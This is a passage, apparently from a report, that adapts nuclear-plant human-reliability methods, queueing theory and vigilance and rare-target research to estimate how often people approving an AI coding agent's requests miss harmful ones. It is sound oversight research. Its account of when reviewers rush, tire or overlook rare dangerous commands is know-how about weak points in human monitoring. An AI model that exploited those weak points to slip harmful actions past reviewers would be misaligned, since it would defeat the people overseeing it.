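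Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, describe how analysts at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland use the curve. On the lower version of the curve, 40 minutes of diagnosis time gives a failure probability of 0.0001. The analysts never use a lower value, however much time the operators have, and they use the curve's mean values for more severe cases.

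Boring, Shirley and colleagues write that these timings come entirely from expert consensus and are therefore "highly speculative". The curve also spans tens of minutes, so it is a poor guide to a decision that a reviewer has to make in under a minute.

### From HCR to HCR/ORE

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, took a different approach in its Human Cognitive Reliability model (HCR) of 1984. An analyst using HCR first decides whether people will act from practised skill, by following rules or by reasoning from knowledge, and picks a curve to match. The analyst then adjusts the median response time, the time by which half of the crews would have responded:

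adjusted median = nominal median × (1 + k₁) × (1 + k₂) × (1 + k₃)

Here k₁ is experience, k₂ is stress and k₃ is the quality of the controls and displays. In the version that Kancev and Hausherr print, insufficient experience and a serious emergency each add 44% to the median, and a poor interface adds 78%. A reviewer who normally needs 40 seconds would need 71 with a poor interface. Very low stress, described in the same list as a vigilance problem, cuts the median by 28%. A bored reviewer may well be faster, but probably because they are checking less.

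EPRI then tested the model in the Operator Reliability Experiments, in which researchers timed crews on control-room simulators. Boring and Gertman report that the researchers observed 117 human interactions among crews from six US plants and gathered more than 1,000 data points. (Boring, Shirley and colleagues report eight plants.) When time was limited, the chance that a crew responded depended strongly on how much time it had. The data did not support the other factors the researchers examined.

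EPRI published a revised method, HCR/ORE, in 1992. It replaces the division into skill, rules and knowledge with types of cue, and assumes that the measured times already reflect conditions such as training and displays. Analysts easily confuse it with the original 1984 HCR model. Boring, Shirley and colleagues describe HCR as a model built on data from the simulator experiments, although those experiments came later and tested it. Kancev and Hausherr combine the spread of response times from the experiments with the 1984 model's adjustments to the median.

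HCR/ORE also assumes a lognormal distribution, which leads to this formula:

P(no response) = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

T is the time available for deciding. It equals the time from the start of the event until it is too late to prevent the harm, minus any delay before the cue and the time needed to carry out the action. T½ is the median response time, and ln is the natural logarithm. σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time, a measure of how much response times vary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard deviations from the average.

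A σ of 0.7 means that about two-thirds of responses take between half and twice the median time. With a σ of 0.38, the same share falls between about 0.7 and 1.5 times the median. The experiments produced these average values for the two main types of US reactor:

| What the crew must do | Boiling-water reactors | Pressurised-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Respond as soon as an alarm or other cue appears | 0.70 | 0.57 |
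| Wait for a second cue, then respond | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Respond before a reading reaches a critical value | 0.75 | 0.77 |

These averages hide a lot of variation. For immediate responses at boiling-water reactors, the reported range runs from 0.40 to 1.00.

The choice between THERP's curve and HCR/ORE can change the results considerably. Kancev and Hausherr applied both to the diagnosis part of 25 operator actions at Gösgen and left the rest of each calculation unchanged. The total error probability rose for 11 actions, fell for 12 and stayed the same for two. One action rose from 0.0045 to 0.053, almost a twelvefold increase, while another fell from 0.014 to 0.0034. Across the plant model, the estimated frequency of core damage fell by about a third. The comparison did not include a count of actual failures, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

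### Applying the formula to the coding-agent reviewer

Suppose that a careful decision about a request takes a median of 40 seconds. That number is an assumption, and a company should replace it with a measurement. For σ, the analyst can borrow 0.7 from the immediate responses at boiling-water reactors. With 54 seconds available, the calculation is:

P(no response) = 1 − Φ[ln(54 / 40) / 0.7] = 1 − Φ(0.43) ≈ 0.33

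The reviewer therefore has about a 33% chance of reaching the end of the 54 seconds without a considered decision, even though the window is 14 seconds longer than the median. The chance would be 21% if σ were 0.38, the lowest average from the experiments, and 35% if it were 0.77, the highest.

The median has a much larger effect, as this table for a 54-second window shows:

| Median time for a careful decision | σ = 0.38 | σ = 0.70 | σ = 1.00 |
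|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.4% | 8% | 16% |
| 40 seconds | 21% | 33% | 38% |
| 54 seconds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 seconds | 85% | 71% | 65% |

A larger σ raises the failure probability when the median decision time is shorter than the window, because more decisions run past the window. If the median is longer than the window, a larger σ lowers the failure probability, because more decisions are quick enough to finish in time. In that case, an analyst who picks a high σ to be cautious could make the result too optimistic.

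The formula can also be solved for the time the reviewer needs. With a median of 40 seconds and a σ of 0.7, cutting the 33% to 10% would take 98 seconds per request, and cutting it to 1% would take 204. Almost all the extra time would go to the slow decisions, since the reviewer would still finish half of all decisions within 40 seconds.

All of this assumes that each request gets at most 54 seconds. But in the worked case the agent waits for an answer, so the reviewer can save time on easy requests and spend it on hard ones. Under the same assumptions, the average careful decision takes 51 seconds, which is above the median because a few decisions are slow. The day's 400 decisions would then take about 5 hours and 41 minutes, and the reviewer would usually finish within six hours.

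That leaves only 19 minutes to spare, and one fairly long break would use them up. If the median were 45 seconds instead of 40, the same work would take about 6 hours and 23 minutes. The 33% figure applies when something forces an even pace, for example if requests expire after 54 seconds or a manager sets an hourly quota. If the queue is flexible, the analyst should compare the total time required with the length of the shift.

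The effect of running out of time also depends on what the software does with unanswered requests. If it runs them automatically, at least 33% of harmful requests get through, and the oversight credit can't exceed 3 even if the reviewer is otherwise perfect. If it blocks them, running out of time causes no misses, but the software turns away more than 130 sound requests a shift, which programmers probably wouldn't tolerate for long.

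### Comparing time required with time available

HCR/ORE treats the time available as a fixed number. In a plant it often varies, because a tank may drain faster in one accident than in another. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, give both times a probability distribution. The time term, Pₜ, is the probability that the time required is at least as long as the time available:

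Pₜ = P(time required ≥ time available)

If both times follow normal distributions and vary independently, the analyst can calculate this as:

Pₜ = 1 − Φ[(μₐ − μᵣ) / √(σₐ² + σᵣ²)]

Here μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the time available, and μᵣ and σᵣ are those of the time required. These σ values are in minutes or seconds, unlike the logarithmic σ in HCR/ORE.

In Xing and colleagues' example, operators have an average of 30 minutes (standard deviation 3) and need an average of 20 minutes (standard deviation 2), so Pₜ is about 0.0027. Doubling both standard deviations would raise Pₜ to about 0.08, even though operators would still have ten minutes to spare on average. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that using a single estimate of the time required can hide the risk from differences between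 crews and conditions.

For the coding-agent reviewer, a fixed window of 54 seconds and the lognormal distribution used above give 33%, the same as HCR/ORE. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 47% and would imply that about a tenth of decisions take less than zero seconds. Xing and colleagues warn about negative times when the standard deviation is large compared with the mean, as it is here.

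They offer analysts with little data the simpler option of estimating five points on the distribution. The analyst might ask when a quarter, half and three-quarters of crews would have finished, and how long the five fastest and five slowest crews out of 100 would take. A company could get all five by timing its reviewers on a sample of requests.

Pₜ is the probability that people run out of time when working at their normal pace. If reviewers speed up, they are less likely to run out of time but more likely to make a mistake. IDHEAS-ECA counts those mistakes in a separate term for errors that people make when they have enough time, and time pressure is one of the factors that raise it. An analyst who times hurried reviewers will therefore get a lower Pₜ and has to account for the additional mistakes in the other term.

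### SPAR-H's time multipliers

SPAR-H doesn't use a curve. The analyst puts the available time into one of five categories and multiplies the starting error probability accordingly. For diagnosis, Boring and Gertman's course materials give these rules:

| Time available | When the category applies | Effect on the error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | People can't finish in time | Failure is certain |
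| Barely adequate | About two-thirds of the nominal time | × 10 |
| Nominal | The usual time for the task | × 1 |
| Extra | One to two times nominal, and more than 30 minutes | × 0.1 |
| Expansive | More than twice nominal, and more than 30 minutes | × 0.01 |

For actions, the multiplier is 10 when people have just enough time to complete the action. It falls to 0.1 when they have at least five times the time required and to 0.01 when they have at least fifty times.

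If the nominal time for judging a request is 40 seconds, the reviewer's 54 seconds is 1.35 times nominal. That is far less than 30 minutes, so the analyst can't use the multiplier for extra time and leaves the diagnosis error probability at 0.01. If the nominal time were 80 seconds, the reviewer would have about two-thirds of it, and the error probability would rise to 0.1. HCR/ORE gives 33% and 71% for the same two cases.

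The methods differ so much because they use time in different ways. SPAR-H treats time as one of several conditions that make a mistake more or less likely, while HCR/ORE estimates how often a decision takes longer than the time available. SPAR-H's categories suit a quick first assessment but are too coarse to show what the company would gain by giving its reviewer 60 seconds instead of 54.

The category for inadequate time is still useful in AI review. Suppose a request runs a script that takes at least three minutes to read, but approval requests expire after 54 seconds. Even a well-trained and motivated reviewer can't make a considered decision on that request, and its miss probability is 1 if expired requests run automatically.

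### How well the curve fits people reviewing AI

Boring and Gertman label the HCR/ORE curves as non-response probabilities and "Not an HEP!" (human error probability). The formula gives the chance that a crew hasn't responded in time, but it doesn't cover a crew that responds promptly and does the wrong thing.

When control room operators fail under time pressure, it is usually by doing nothing while the plant gets worse. A reviewer can fail by clicking approve, which is very easy. Wrongly approving a command may also take less time than correctly rejecting it, because a reviewer has to understand the command to find the danger in it but can approve it unread.

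As a result, an analyst who takes response times from ordinary approval logs can greatly underestimate the miss probability. Suppose reviewers approve requests after a median of five seconds because they barely look at them. With a σ of 0.7 and a 54-second window, the formula gives a non-response probability of about 0.03%. If the analyst mistook this for the miss probability, the credit would be about 3,000, and it would rise further if reviewers paid even less attention and approved requests faster.

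To avoid this, the analyst should time reviewers on requests with known answers and use only the times for decisions they got right after examining the evidence. Even this sample will lean towards easy cases, because the hardest requests produce fewer correct decisions. The analyst should also record which requests reviewers got wrong or gave up on, and include those failures elsewhere in the estimate.

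Boring and Gertman describe HCR/ORE as ideally suited to events in which crews have limited time and respond mainly to immediate alarms. The coding-agent reviewer gets no alarm, so they have to find the problem before they can respond to it, and may never find it.

Most of the simulator crews' tasks also took much longer than 54 seconds. Among the median times that Boring, Shirley and colleagues list, only manually shutting down the reactor took less than a minute (16 seconds in one type of plant and 18 in the other). Isolating a faulty steam generator after a tube rupture took about eight minutes. Working out what an unfamiliar script does is more like the slower tasks, but a reviewer with 54 seconds has only enough time for the fastest kind of response.

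The curve fits some oversight jobs better, such as an engineer answering an alarm by following a written shutdown procedure. The engineer has a real deadline, and doing nothing would be the failure. Suppose the alarm comes six minutes before an agent overwrites a company's last good backup, and the procedure takes one minute, which leaves five for deciding. If the median decision time is two minutes and σ is 0.7, the chance of no decision in time is about 10%, though the σ still comes from reactor crews.

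### When time is not the limit

In the formula, the failure probability always approaches zero as the reviewer gets more time. If the coding-agent reviewer had ten minutes per request instead of 54 seconds, the chance that they make no considered decision would fall to about 1 in 18,000. Using that figure as the miss probability would assume that people eventually notice everything, but a reviewer who doesn't know what a stray tilde does in a delete command could look at it for ten minutes and still approve it.

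Boring and Gertman therefore call HCR/ORE overly optimistic for events that are not limited by time. EPRI published a companion method, the Cause-Based Decision Tree, partly to put a lower limit on HCR/ORE's results. The analyst works through eight ways a crew can fail. Four concern information, which may be unavailable, ignored, misread or misleading. The other four concern procedures, where the crew may skip a step, misinterpret an instruction, get the logic wrong or deliberately break a rule.

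The tree for misleading information is especially relevant to AI review. If the cues differ from what the procedure describes, and the operators have had no warning or training to help them recognise the difference, the failure probability is 1, regardless of any extra time. A language model's confident but false explanation of a command could mislead a reviewer in a similar way, though EPRI's values are for control-room indicators and a company would have to measure its own values.

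In the worked case, some of the testers behind the starting miss probability of 86% may have approved the dangerous command because they were in a hurry. The analyst should therefore add a time term only to the extent that the company's reviewer has less time per request than the testers had, rather than adding the full 33%.

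## Accounting for workload and review quotas

The coding-agent reviewer has 54 seconds per request because the company sends 400 requests to one person in six hours. Changing the volume, the hours or the number of reviewers changes the time available:

seconds per item = reviewers × hours per reviewer × 3,600 / items

With 200 requests a shift, the reviewer would have 108 seconds for each. The HCR/ORE formula, with the same median of 40 seconds and σ of 0.7, then gives:

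P(no response) = 1 − Φ[ln(108 / 40) / 0.7] = 1 − Φ(1.42) ≈ 0.08

Halving the volume therefore cuts the chance of no considered decision from about 33% to about 8%. Quotas can raise it. If a manager expects 100 decisions an hour, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each, which is less than the median, and the chance becomes 56%.

As before, these percentages apply only when something forces the reviewer to work at an even pace. If the reviewer takes longer over a hard request, other requests pile up.

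### How a queue rewards haste

Requests don't arrive neatly every 54 seconds. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request:

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + C²) / 2

Here s is the average time per check, 51 seconds under the assumptions above. ρ (rho) is the share of the shift that the reviewer spends checking. C² is the variance of the checking times divided by the square of their mean, and a σ of 0.7 makes it 0.63. As ρ approaches 1, the term 1 − ρ approaches 0 and the wait grows very quickly.

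| Requests per shift | Time available for each | Share of shift spent checking | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 108 seconds | 47% | about 40 seconds |
| 300 | 72 seconds | 71% | 1.7 minutes |
| 360 | 60 seconds | 85% | 4 minutes |
| 400 | 54 seconds | 95% | 12 minutes |

Going from 360 requests to 400 adds 11% to the work but triples the wait. The formula describes a queue that has had time to settle, so the wait would be somewhat less than 12 minutes for a reviewer who starts the day with no backlog. Above about 420 requests, the reviewer can't keep up.

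A reviewer with 400 requests who cut the average check from 51 seconds to 46 would shorten the wait from 12 minutes to less than 4. Programmers would notice the faster answers immediately, while a missed error might go undetected for months. At 200 requests, the same cut would save programmers only about ten seconds of waiting, so the reviewer would have much less reason to hurry.

High volume can also affect several performance-shaping factors at once. The draft collection of error data that Xing and colleagues prepared for the NRC has separate tables for staffing, multitasking, mental fatigue and time pressure, and another for combinations of factors. An analyst who raised the miss probability for all four factors because of one long queue could easily count the same problem more than once.

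### What happens to detection when people speed up

In a small experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. Because the researchers assigned the scans at random, the extra speed probably caused most of the difference, though 22 misses are too few to say how large the effect is. The rates of 10% and 27% also can't be used as miss probabilities, because they count misses per scan rather than per abnormality that the radiologists could have found.

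Larger studies have mostly observed radiologists at work without changing their speed. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined 5,191 bowel scans that seven radiologists had checked for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Radiologists who took longer over normal scans than their colleagues at the same hospital found more polyps, but the effect was small. The detection rate rose by 1% for each 16% increase in reading time.

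The number of scans in a day mattered more. Doctors later confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in only 7.6% when it was the fifth or later. Haste can't fully explain the drop, because at one of the two hospitals radiologists spent as long on late scans as on early ones, so fatigue may explain some of it. Comparing the two hospitals reveals little about the effect of speed, because they used different software and may have had different patients. The hospital with steady reading times took longer per normal scan, 35 minutes against 17, but its radiologists found polyps in a smaller share of patients.

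One study found no link between speed and errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists averaged 25.8 minutes per scan on 27 CT scans with reporting discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans. Reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference of several minutes. Difficult scans may also take longer and produce more errors, which would hide any harm from rushing.

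Radiologists who choose to work fast may not be careless. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two specialists, Muroff and Berlin, warned against generalising from studies with few radiologists and few scans.

The evidence is good enough to expect more misses when a company forces reviewers to work much faster than usual, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for other jobs. Major misses rose by a factor of 2.7 in the experiment. Multiplying the worked case's starting miss probability of 0.86 by 2.7 would give 2.3, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. A company can learn more by measuring its own reviewers' catch rate at 200 requests a shift and again at 400.

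### Capping the number of items

Cytotechnologists are laboratory workers who search slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives their limit in the United States as 100 slides in an eight-hour period and 12.5 an hour, which works out to an average of at least 4 minutes and 48 seconds per slide. Federal law requires them to record how many slides they screen in each 24 hours and how long they spend on them. Laboratories are also expected to set a maximum for each person, which they can do by comparing that person's accuracy with their speed.

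The records can show that a worker stayed under the limit, but not whether the limit helped them find more cancers. Someone could screen 100 slides in a day and still rush through the last 20. It is also hard to tell whether a national limit has reduced errors, because no similar laboratories operate without one.

A cap on the number of items also stops matching the workload when the work per item changes. *Informatics applied to cytology* reports that higher slide counts are generally accepted when a computer has already imaged and screened the slides, because people then examine a smaller area of each one. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* notes that faster, computer-assisted screening makes new workload limits necessary. A higher cap is reasonable only if the software rarely leaves dangerous cells out of the areas it selects for people to examine.

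The company in the worked case could use the time formula to cap the number of requests a reviewer handles. The reviewer needs 98 seconds per request to bring the chance of not making a considered decision down to 10%, which allows 220 requests in six hours. If the requests became longer, the company would have to time its reviewers again and lower the cap.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, citing documents, that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). At that speed, 300,000 decisions would take about 100 hours. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes a lawsuit alleging that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. ProPublica and the law firm behind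 the suit concluded that the doctors must have confirmed denials in bulk.

Cigna disputes this account. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes the process, known as PxDx, as a simple way to speed up payments for common, relatively low-cost care, and says it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". But if the 1.2-second figure is accurate, the doctor's approval could add almost nothing, whatever produced the list of denials. Even if a considered decision took a median of only ten seconds, the time formula would give a 99.9% chance that the doctor had not reached one in 1.2 seconds.

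The California lawsuit is still going on more than three years later. A judge ruled partly in Cigna's favor, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff and left two. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. No trial has yet tested whether the doctors reviewed the claims properly.

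### A company that doubled its output

AI can also raise the volume of work to review faster than a company adds reviewers. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) merged into the main code per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, they were producing 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

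The number of developers also grew, so the total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each roughly doubled. In the worked case, that would mean going from 200 requests a shift to 400. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests, each 1.7 times as long, would have about 3.5 times as many lines to read.

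People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the company handled most of the growth with automated AI review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If harmful changes were equally common in pull requests with and without human review, the maximum risk-reduction credit for human review would have fallen from about 9 to about 3.

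Reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. If none did, review would justify a credit of only 1.3, even if reviewers who commented caught every error.

He and colleagues also found signs of a queue. Before volume grew, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times improved in 2026 because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

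Despite all this, the merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes (reverts) stayed about the same. This could mean that the automated reviewers made up for the missing human attention. But a flat revert rate can't show that human review held up, because it depends on several things at once:

revert rate ≈ share harmful × miss probability × chance that someone notices and reverts

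Suppose that better coding tools cut the share of harmful changes from 2% to 1%, while the probability that human reviewers miss a harmful change doubled from 30% to 60%. Harmful changes would still get through at a rate of 0.6%, so the revert rate would not change, but the credit for human review would fall from 3.3 to 1.7.

Developers also revert a change only if they notice a problem with it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and may be less likely to be found if fewer people read the code. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. At the usage levels of April 2026, AI use was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones. They found that developers were not disproportionately likely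 to open a fix after merging AI-written code, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations working on AI. Their staff reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that it has more to do with who uses AI heavily than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review.

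### When more reviewers help

With two reviewers in the worked case, each would have 200 requests a shift and 108 seconds per request. The benefit depends on how well they judge requests when they have enough time. Suppose requests run automatically when the time is up, and a reviewer who reaches a considered decision misses 10% of harmful requests. Adding the second reviewer would then cut the number of harmful requests that get through from about 40 of the year's 100 to about 17, and raise the credit from 2.5 to 5.9.

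If the reviewers instead missed 86% of harmful requests even with enough time, the second reviewer would reduce the number getting through each year from about 91 to 87. The company would pay an extra salary to stop about four requests a year, and would do better to fix whatever prevents reviewers from recognising them.

Extra staff also help little if the company uses them to raise the volume of requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, keeping the load per reviewer constant would have required 3.1 times as many reviewers, not 1.5. Having two people check every request doesn't save time either, because each still has 400 to review in a shift. The second person may catch some of the first one's misses, but both will be rushing through the same difficult requests.

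Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Such a rule may improve each decision, but it sends a growing number of reviews to a limited group of experienced people who usually have other work, and hiring more of them can be slow.

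A company may instead be able to reduce the volume of reviews by choosing a different AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If those shares applied to the 400 requests in the worked case, the reviewer would have about 138 seconds per reviewed request with the first system and 182 with the second.

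## Accounting for long sessions and rare errors

A reviewer with plenty of time for each request can still miss harmful ones after hours of work, or because harmful requests are very rare. These two problems need separate adjustments, though analysts often merge them. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on. The prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and it can affect a reviewer even at the start of a session.

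### How detection falls during a session

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they watched, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. He studied this with a clock-like device whose pointer moved in steps, and observers had to report its occasional double steps. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that he found a robust decline in detection after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

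The decline usually comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it within the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Its size varies with the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes of monotonous work. Short signals and a fast stream of events make the decline worse. People who must compare each event with a remembered standard are more likely to lose sensitivity when events come quickly, so it also helps to keep everything needed for the judgement in view.

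These findings apply only partly to an approval queue. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a coding agent's request stays on the screen until the reviewer answers. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Yet the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment fell from about 17% to about 5%, even though their prompts also waited for an answer. A lasting display evidently doesn't help much if people stop reading it. Someone watching a live log of an agent's actions scroll past is closer to Mackworth's observers.

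### Why detection falls

There are several rival explanations. According to overload theories, watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. According to underload theories, it is so dull that the mind wanders, and according to motivational theories, people become less willing to make the effort. Observers may also expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this last explanation, but they doubt that any single one covers every case.

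In signal detection terms, detection can fall because observers lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter criterion. Researchers have disagreed about the cause since 1963, when one pair of experimenters attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions.

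Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss of sensitivity could be a statistical illusion. Observers in many vigilance tasks make almost no false calls. If they become stricter, their hits fall but their false calls can barely fall, so the standard calculation shows a loss of sensitivity even if there was none. In the researchers' experiment, people looked for words that named four-legged animals, and some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs. The lures produced enough false calls to distinguish stricter judgment from lost sensitivity. Comparing only the responses to targets and lures, the researchers found that people had become stricter but no less sensitive.

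Klein and Feltmate accept that such illusions happen but think they don't justify ruling out sensitivity loss in every task. They also point to lapses, in which people stop attending altogether. When researchers reanalysed one large experiment with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity. In the September 2026 editorial *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still describe the cause as a central open question.

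A company can learn something about the cause of a fall in catches from its own reviewers' false calls. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone can't show whether sensitivity or criterion has changed. If Anthropic's testers kept the rough sensitivity of 0.8 estimated earlier and only their criterion changed, their false calls would fall from about 4% to 0.8% as their catches fell. If false calls stayed level while catches fell, the testers would have lost sensitivity. Lapses are harder to identify because a reviewer who approves some requests unread makes both fewer catches and fewer false calls.

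The testers may also have been learning rather than tiring, since 50 harmless prompts gave them good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. If so, a break would help them little, but a single obviously dangerous command might make them alert again.

### Why people miss rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task somewhat like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

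Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replicated the effect with different pictures. They also reported false calls, which makes it possible to calculate sensitivity and criterion from the averages:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False calls | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
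| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Sensitivity hardly changed. People could tell tools from other objects as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. These figures come from only ten people, but larger reviews have found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards a stricter criterion when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

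People also give up sooner when targets are rare. According to one leading account, they need more evidence to call something a target and search for less time before answering "no". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each picture when targets were rare. A reviewer might similarly read the first line of a long command and skip the rest. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

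Fleck and Mitroff think many of the misses happen because people press the wrong key. They let ten other people press a key to reverse their previous answer, and this group missed only 10% of the tools at 2% prevalence, down from 27% before corrections. Many had evidently seen the tool just as they pressed the wrong key. The group averaged less than three seconds per picture. A reviewer who approves commands every few seconds might make the same mistake, but one who uses the full 54 seconds probably wouldn't.

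Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when people learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because the feedback repeatedly showed them that targets were rare. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and people included more borderline items in a category as it became rarer. A reviewer could likewise start rejecting slightly odd commands. In practice, though, programmers complain about false calls, while misses draw no complaints until someone discovers them.

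### Whether professionals miss rare errors too

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. Later evidence suggests that it does apply. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. These miss rates correspond to oversight credits of 3.3 and 8.3.

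Airport screeners also miss more banned objects when those objects are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners several sets of bags to check. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth, where the screeners spotted them better. The improvement carried over to the last set, when the objects were scarce again. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined. An analyst therefore shouldn't lower the miss probability for rare errors just because the reviewers are experienced.

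Few experiments use targets as rare as the 1 in 1,000 of the worked case. The best evidence comes from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, describes a logarithmic relationship, so each tenfold fall in frequency lowers the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The players weren't professionals and nobody's safety depended on them, but the results show that the frequency of each type of error matters, as well as the total. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a specific type of error, such as a stray tilde in a delete command, may appear in only 1 in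 100,000.

### What happens when the AI system improves

If an AI system makes fewer errors, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. Suppose the company in the worked case has much better reviewers than the starting estimate assumes, and they miss only 10% of the year's 100 harmful requests, so 10 get through. A new version of the agent then makes only 10 harmful requests a year. If reviewers now miss 30% of them, 3 get through, instead of the 1 that would have at the old miss rate. The harm falls by a factor of 3.3 instead of 10, and the oversight credit drops from 10 to 3.3.

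A rise of that size is what signal detection theory predicts for an ideal reviewer with a sensitivity of 3. Such a reviewer sets the criterion where the expected cost of approving a request equals the expected cost of rejecting it. When harmful requests become ten times rarer, the evidence in a request has to favour harm ten times as strongly to justify a rejection. In the model with two bell curves, this raises the criterion by:

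criterion shift = ln(10) / sensitivity = 2.3 / 3 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations

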